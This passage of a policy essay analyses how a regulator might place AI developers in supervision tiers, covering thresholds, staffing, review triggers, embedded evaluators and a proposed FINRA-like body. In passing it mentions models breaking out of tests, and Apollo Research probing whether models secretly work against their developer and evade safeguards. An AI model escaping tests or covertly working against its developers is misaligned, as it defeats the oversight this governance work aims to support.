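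Old test results lengthen the delay. If a regulator chooses a tier using four-month-old results and reviews that choice a year later, task length will have grown 16-fold since the tests. Changing the tiers themselves also takes time, especially where only a legislature can do it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds but recommends that regulators be able to revise them quickly, as the European Commission can, because better training methods will make any fixed number obsolete.

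Task length alone doesn't measure risk, however. A model that can do 80 hours of bookkeeping isn't eight times as dangerous as one that can do 10 hours. Risk also depends on which tasks the model can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work, and some harmful tasks are short. Rapid growth in task length is a reason to review a developer's tier soon, but it isn't enough to determine which tier the developer belongs in.

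### The case that a few large companies matter most

Many of these errors would do little harm if the highest risks are concentrated in a few very large companies, because any sensible measure would catch those companies. OpenAI, for example, stayed above the states' compute line even when GPT-5 used less compute, and a test based on research spending or capability would also have put it at the top. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a regulator would already have been watching. Britain's FSA likewise easily decided which firms belonged at the very top, but had difficulty with the many firms in between.

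There is also some evidence that the leaders are staying ahead. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. Compute may also become a better guide again. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, because developers would soon run out of easy gains from later training and return to larger runs. Ansari criticizes relying on compute alone but still considers it useful for a first selection of models to examine.

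This argument is strongest for dangers that come from being first. When a new model finds a security flaw in widely used software, companies can repair it before open-weight models can exploit it, so the leader poses most of the risk and a four-month lag is valuable. The argument is much weaker for dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it matters little that another model could do so four months earlier, unless someone used that time to develop a defence. In that case, the developers most likely to be in the wrong tier are those close behind the leaders, and there will be more of them every year.

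## Supervising AI developers when the tier may be wrong

A supervisor would have to place AI developers in tiers using unreliable measures, and might have only months to correct a mistake. The main proposals focus on the few largest companies and offer little for the developers just behind them. A regulator could fill that gap with methods already used in banking, nuclear power and pollution control, but it would have to decide how to spread a small staff across many developers.

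### Three proposals for the top tier

Wills proposes forbidding developers to train a model above a compute threshold unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would start by receiving regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information and observe internal meetings, and if they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or revoke a licence. They would also learn about new capabilities while the model was still secret.

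Wills does not set out a lower tier, and his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, suggests why. Supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, so he would use it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and where the aim matters more than the risks of that discretion. Supervising most small developers would not meet these conditions. It might for a few, but a regulator that has no contact with small developers can't find out which.

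A more intensive version is dedicated continuous supervision, in which the regulator assigns a permanent team to each company and collects information from it all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff dedicated to each of the eight largest US banking groups. Supporters argue that frontier developers need similar treatment because outsiders find them hard to understand, their risks can change between scheduled examinations, and a failure could do enormous harm. This is affordable only if it covers a few companies, and supporters count three to six in the United States. They accept that a tiered structure may be needed if frontier capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, but they don't design one.

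Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It would cover only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The federal government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Its examiners would check whether each framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it, which goes further than the state laws.

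A developer would have no duties under ARI's plan unless it met both of ARI's tests, although state laws could still apply to it. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability. These changes would apply to every developer, but the plan includes no obvious way to cover a single worrying developer between reviews. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending would catch some companies that get good results from little compute, but it also covers only the largest companies.

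### Placing uncertain cases in the higher tier

When a regulator can't tell which of two tiers a developer belongs in, it should start with the higher one and wait for evidence before moving the developer down. The cut-off formula supports this when the possible harm is very large, because even a small chance that the developer is dangerous can justify the cost of close supervision.

The regulator needs to define "uncertain", or officials could apply the rule to anyone. It could call a company's tier uncertain when the plausible range of a measure includes the threshold. Suppose analysts estimate that a company used 7 × 10^25 operations to train its latest model, and such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so the regulator would treat the company as above 10^26 until it produced its training records. An honest company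 could settle the question within days. Uncertainty about capability would take longer to resolve, because the developer may not know the answer either. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

At first, the regulator should only give a company in the higher tier more attention. It can easily stop after a few months of extra questions if it turns out to be wrong, but the company can't easily undo an expensive audit or a cancelled release. The heavier legal duties can therefore wait until the regulator has confirmed the tier.

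OpenAI has used a similar rule for its own models. It grades their hacking ability, with "High" just below "Critical". Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). *Path to Astra* (September 2026) records that OpenAI assigned the Critical level on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for a firm result, it could have used the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

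This shows that a developer can act before it is sure, at least when classifying its own model. One confirmed case isn't enough to judge how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI also chose the tests and levels itself. A regulator would need to be able to start the process when a company doesn't want to.

### A minimum for every developer

The regulator can't reconsider the tier of a company it doesn't know about, so it needs a register. A rule could require every developer to register once it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^24 operations. That would take 1,000 chips like those in the earlier example about 29 days, so the rule would leave out most students and hobbyists. It would cover the developer of Kimi K2.5, a model that the EU and state thresholds both miss. But it would miss a company that removes the safeguards from someone else's model, because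 that takes far less compute. The regulator would have to learn about such companies from incidents, complaints and the websites that host models.

Every registered developer would have the same minimum contact with the regulator, which might be a named official, a short annual return and a half-day call each quarter. Each developer would also have to report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. Calls to 80 small developers would take 160 working days a year, which is less than one full-time official works.

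The regulator should ask for figures it can check. ARI wants covered developers to report every quarter on how far AI has taken over their own research, and to file another report within four business days of any major change. The main figures would be ones like the share of compute used by AI systems doing research autonomously. Developers could add estimates of how many hours of human work those systems replaced, but only as a supplement. That limit is sensible because Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up to be far higher than METR's estimate for the whole company.

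ARI would also ask how much of the AI's work people review. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 pieces of research code in one quarter and staff check 2,000 of them, or 20 per cent. A year later the systems produce 100,000 and staff still check 2,000. The company can truthfully report that its staff review as much code as ever, but the share they review has fallen to 2 per cent.

Small developers would need only a simplified version, covering their largest training run, what they use their unreleased models for, and any incidents. ARI would never penalise developers for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect those that correct their own mistakes in good faith. Both rules would be useful in the lower tiers, where the regulator depends most on what developers report.

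### Sixty staff and 100 developers

Suppose a regulator has 60 staff for 100 developers and divides them as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Developers | Staff | Staff time for each developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5 | 45 | 9 full-time staff |
| Close behind | 15 | 10 | About 147 working days |
| Small | 80 | 5 | About 14 working days |

The regulator assigns nine people to each frontier developer, 144 times as much attention as a small one gets. That is still well below the 15 to 20 people the Federal Reserve assigned to each of its largest banks in 2014. Matching that level for five developers would take 75 to 100 staff, more than the regulator has.

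Suppose a proper check of a small developer takes a quarter of a staff-year, or 55 working days. An official compares the reported compute with the training logs, reads the incident records and repeats some of the developer's tests. Five staff can do 20 such checks a year, so each small developer can expect one every four years on average. If capability keeps doubling every four months on METR's measure, it will double 12 times in those four years. If the regulator picks the 20 developers at random from the full list each year, about a third of small developers will go four years without a check.

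Checking every small developer once per doubling would require 240 checks a year and occupy all 60 staff. Random checks therefore can't be the main way to find a small developer that has become dangerous, though they still help test the tiers and encourage honest reports.

Random selection is also useful in the top tier, for choosing which of a developer's safety tests to repeat. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and reports two of them wrongly. If supervisors repeat ten at random, they have a 44 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. If they draw ten from the full 40 again every quarter and the errors remain, the chance rises to 90 per cent over a year.

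Supervisors should also vary which version of the model they test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this conclusion because its business is evaluating models and it had been preparing to work inside AI companies, but the timing of the break-in supports the conclusion.

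### Events that should prompt a review

Most corrections will have to come from triggers, which are events that make the regulator reconsider a developer's tier at once. ARI would let an incident report or a whistleblower prompt a special examination. For AI developers, the most useful triggers would be:

| Event | Why it can't wait for the next review | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A training run is about to pass a compute threshold | Staff may use the model long before its release | Agree on tests during training |
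| AI systems take over much more of the research | Capability may grow faster than the timetable assumes | Check how much of the work people still review |
| A model breaks out of a test or harms an outsider | The same controls may be failing elsewhere in the company | Secure the records and interview staff |
| An outside test puts a small developer's model near the frontier | Its tier probably depends on its size or compute | Repeat the test and move the developer up provisionally |
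| A developer plans to release a capable model for download | Nobody can recall the copies | Finish the review before the release |

Suppose each small developer sets off a trigger every two years, a first look takes two days, and one in ten first looks leads to a full 55-day check. Responding to triggers would then take 300 staff days a year. After that and the quarterly calls, the five staff would have 640 days left for random checks. That is enough for 11 or 12 a year, so each small developer would get one only about once every seven years.

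Following up triggers is probably still the better use of officials' time, because a good trigger can lead them to the right developer within weeks. But several of the triggers depend on developers to report their own problems. The regulator should therefore pay for some that don't, such as its own tests of models that anyone can download and a confidential line for employees.

### A dated way down

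If developers placed in the top tier as a precaution had no way to leave it, the tier would gradually fill. If three developers whose tier is uncertain entered each year and none left, after three years 14 developers would share the 45 staff meant for five, and each would have about three staff supervising it instead of nine.

LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that a threshold can include models that turn out to be harmless and miss dangerous ones. It expects lawmakers to want to remove duties from models that have proved safe. The state laws have no procedure for doing this for a single developer. ARI's plan includes a review cycle and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is far too long for one company to wait for a decision.

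Each provisional placement should therefore have a date by which the regulator must confirm it or move the developer down. Three people working for four months would use one staff-year, which the regulator could find by borrowing one person from each of three frontier teams. The regulator should also state at the start what evidence would settle the question, such as complete compute records or tests that its own staff have run. A developer whose only large model is no more capable than ones people can freely download would have a good case for moving down, provided it wasn't training another.

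There also has to be a rule for what happens if the regulator misses the date. Ending the placement automatically could release a dangerous developer just because the office was busy, while continuing it could leave a safe developer waiting indefinitely. Extra attention does much less harm than a missed danger, so the placement should continue, but the developer should then be able to demand a decision from an official outside the original team. An order to stop work should instead lapse by default, because it does much more damage if it is wrong. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

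### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest thing to close supervision in late 2026 was voluntary. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to use external auditors or evaluators.

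Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

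Anthropic is also putting its evaluators in tiers. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons part of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier. Evaluators described as "independent" therefore differ greatly in how free they are to report bad news.

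OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they are good choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI gives each one only the access its assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether the company's models might secretly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect this. They can't publish something an OpenAI employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

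Apollo's examination takes six people four months, or two staff-years, eight times as much as the small-developer check in the staffing example. It is substantial but temporary, and capability could double before it ends. METR's team has broader access, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models improve.

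The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's standard says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to avoid upsetting a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

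In Wills's terms, these evaluators have the first element of supervision, non-public information, but lack the second, because they can't make a company do anything. They may show that a company's controls are weaker than it claims. But they won't find a small developer that belongs in the top tier, because they are working at two companies that a sensible regulator would already put there.

### A FINRA for AI

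TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the brokerage industry funds and the US government oversees. AI companies would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become compulsory for sale in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

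Hassabis would include models from any country, whether or not people can download them, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. A start-up that cheaply matched the leading developers would therefore be exempt. Testing in the last 30 days would also miss harm during development, unless the body could look further back.

Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label because it is prestigious, whereas American banks hold back their growth to avoid a higher tier. The label's appeal is an unusual strength of the plan, and it may work while the tests are voluntary and brief. A company would probably value the label less once the body could keep its model off the market.

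Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a body's success would depend on details still undecided. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether the Constitution would allow such a regulator. American courts limit how far the government can hand its powers to private organisations, so a body that could block a model would need much closer public control than one that only tested it.

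Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, but at the start of December it was still a proposal. Tam's *United States*, a summary of American AI safety law written after the White House accord, describes a federal approach that relies mainly on voluntary safeguards. Bills that would require audits, incident reports and pre-release tests had not become law. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve AI safety standards with yearly independent examinations, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). If the standards work like ordinary listing rules, they will apply only to companies that list on that exchange, which few small developers are likely to do.

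### Objections to closer supervision

Close contact can make supervisors too friendly to the companies they watch, a problem known as regulatory capture. They may come to share a company's outlook or hope for a job there, and confidentiality hides lenient decisions from the public. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Similarly, ARI would eventually let accredited private firms do some examinations, but only the government could write the standards or impose penalties.

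Banking and nuclear regulators limit capture by rotating staff between firms, making them wait before joining a firm they supervised, and examining one subject across several firms at once. If each supervisor moves every five years, nine of the 45 frontier staff will be reassigned to a different developer each year, which is manageable, though each team will lose some of its knowledge. ARI would also pass examination fees through a government fund and cap the share of a private examiner's income that comes from one developer. But with only five developers to examine, an examiner with no other customers must get at least 20 per cent of its income from one of them, so the cap couldn't be very strict. Capture is a smaller risk in the low tier, where supervisors hardly know the firms.

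The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting these risks or judging the companies' safeguards. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract experts even though the government can't match industry pay. ARI would add special hiring and pay rules, and expects that staff time will eventually be scarcer than competence. That seems optimistic, because private examiners would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the government and the developers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new evaluators, for more than $5 billion. A regulator might do better to hire fewer AI specialists and more people who can read logs, trace money and interview staff, since much of a check requires those skills.

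Small and open-source developers have a fair complaint about the cost of supervision. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks of all kinds. If the contact floor takes a small developer five working days a year, and a check takes another 20 days once every four years, the average is ten days a year. That is 0.2 per cent of the working time of a 20-person company, but 1.5 per cent for a three-person company, which is a larger share than the average firm spends on all regulation. The smallest developers should therefore get a shorter return and a simpler check.

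O'Keefe and Frazier suggest delaying some duties until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This suits expensive duties such as detailed safety reports, but it is a poor fit for the contact floor because registration is already cheap. If a regulator waits for better AI, small developers will have better AI by then too, and the regulator will still have no register. For open-source projects, the duty to register should apply to whoever pays for the training run, so that volunteers who contribute code and people who download the model don't have to register.

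Supervisors would also hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. Wills accepts that this would make them a target for hackers, and Reuters reports that fear of losing trade secrets was a main sticking point in the companies' talks with evaluators. The regulator can reduce the risk by examining models at the developer's offices and never taking copies. Most examinations can also do without some information, such as the details of new training methods. But staff who rotate between companies would still take what they know with them. Rotation helps against capture but makes leaks more likely, so a regulator may have to keep people with the most sensitive knowledge at one company for longer.

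The last danger is that officials will use their discretion unfairly. According to TechCentral, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, the US government showed that it could switch off a leading model, Fable 5, overnight. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases without specifying why. Companies might reasonably fear a law that gave officials even more discretion.

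But the government that made these decisions had no settled rules for supervising AI, so they are as much an argument for writing some. A law can give supervisors wide discretion to ask questions and much less to impose penalties. Supervisors could move a developer to a higher attention tier on modest evidence, as long as they gave written reasons and the developer could appeal. Under ARI's plan, to keep a model switched off beyond the first 72 hours, the government would have to show a court substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or about to happen.
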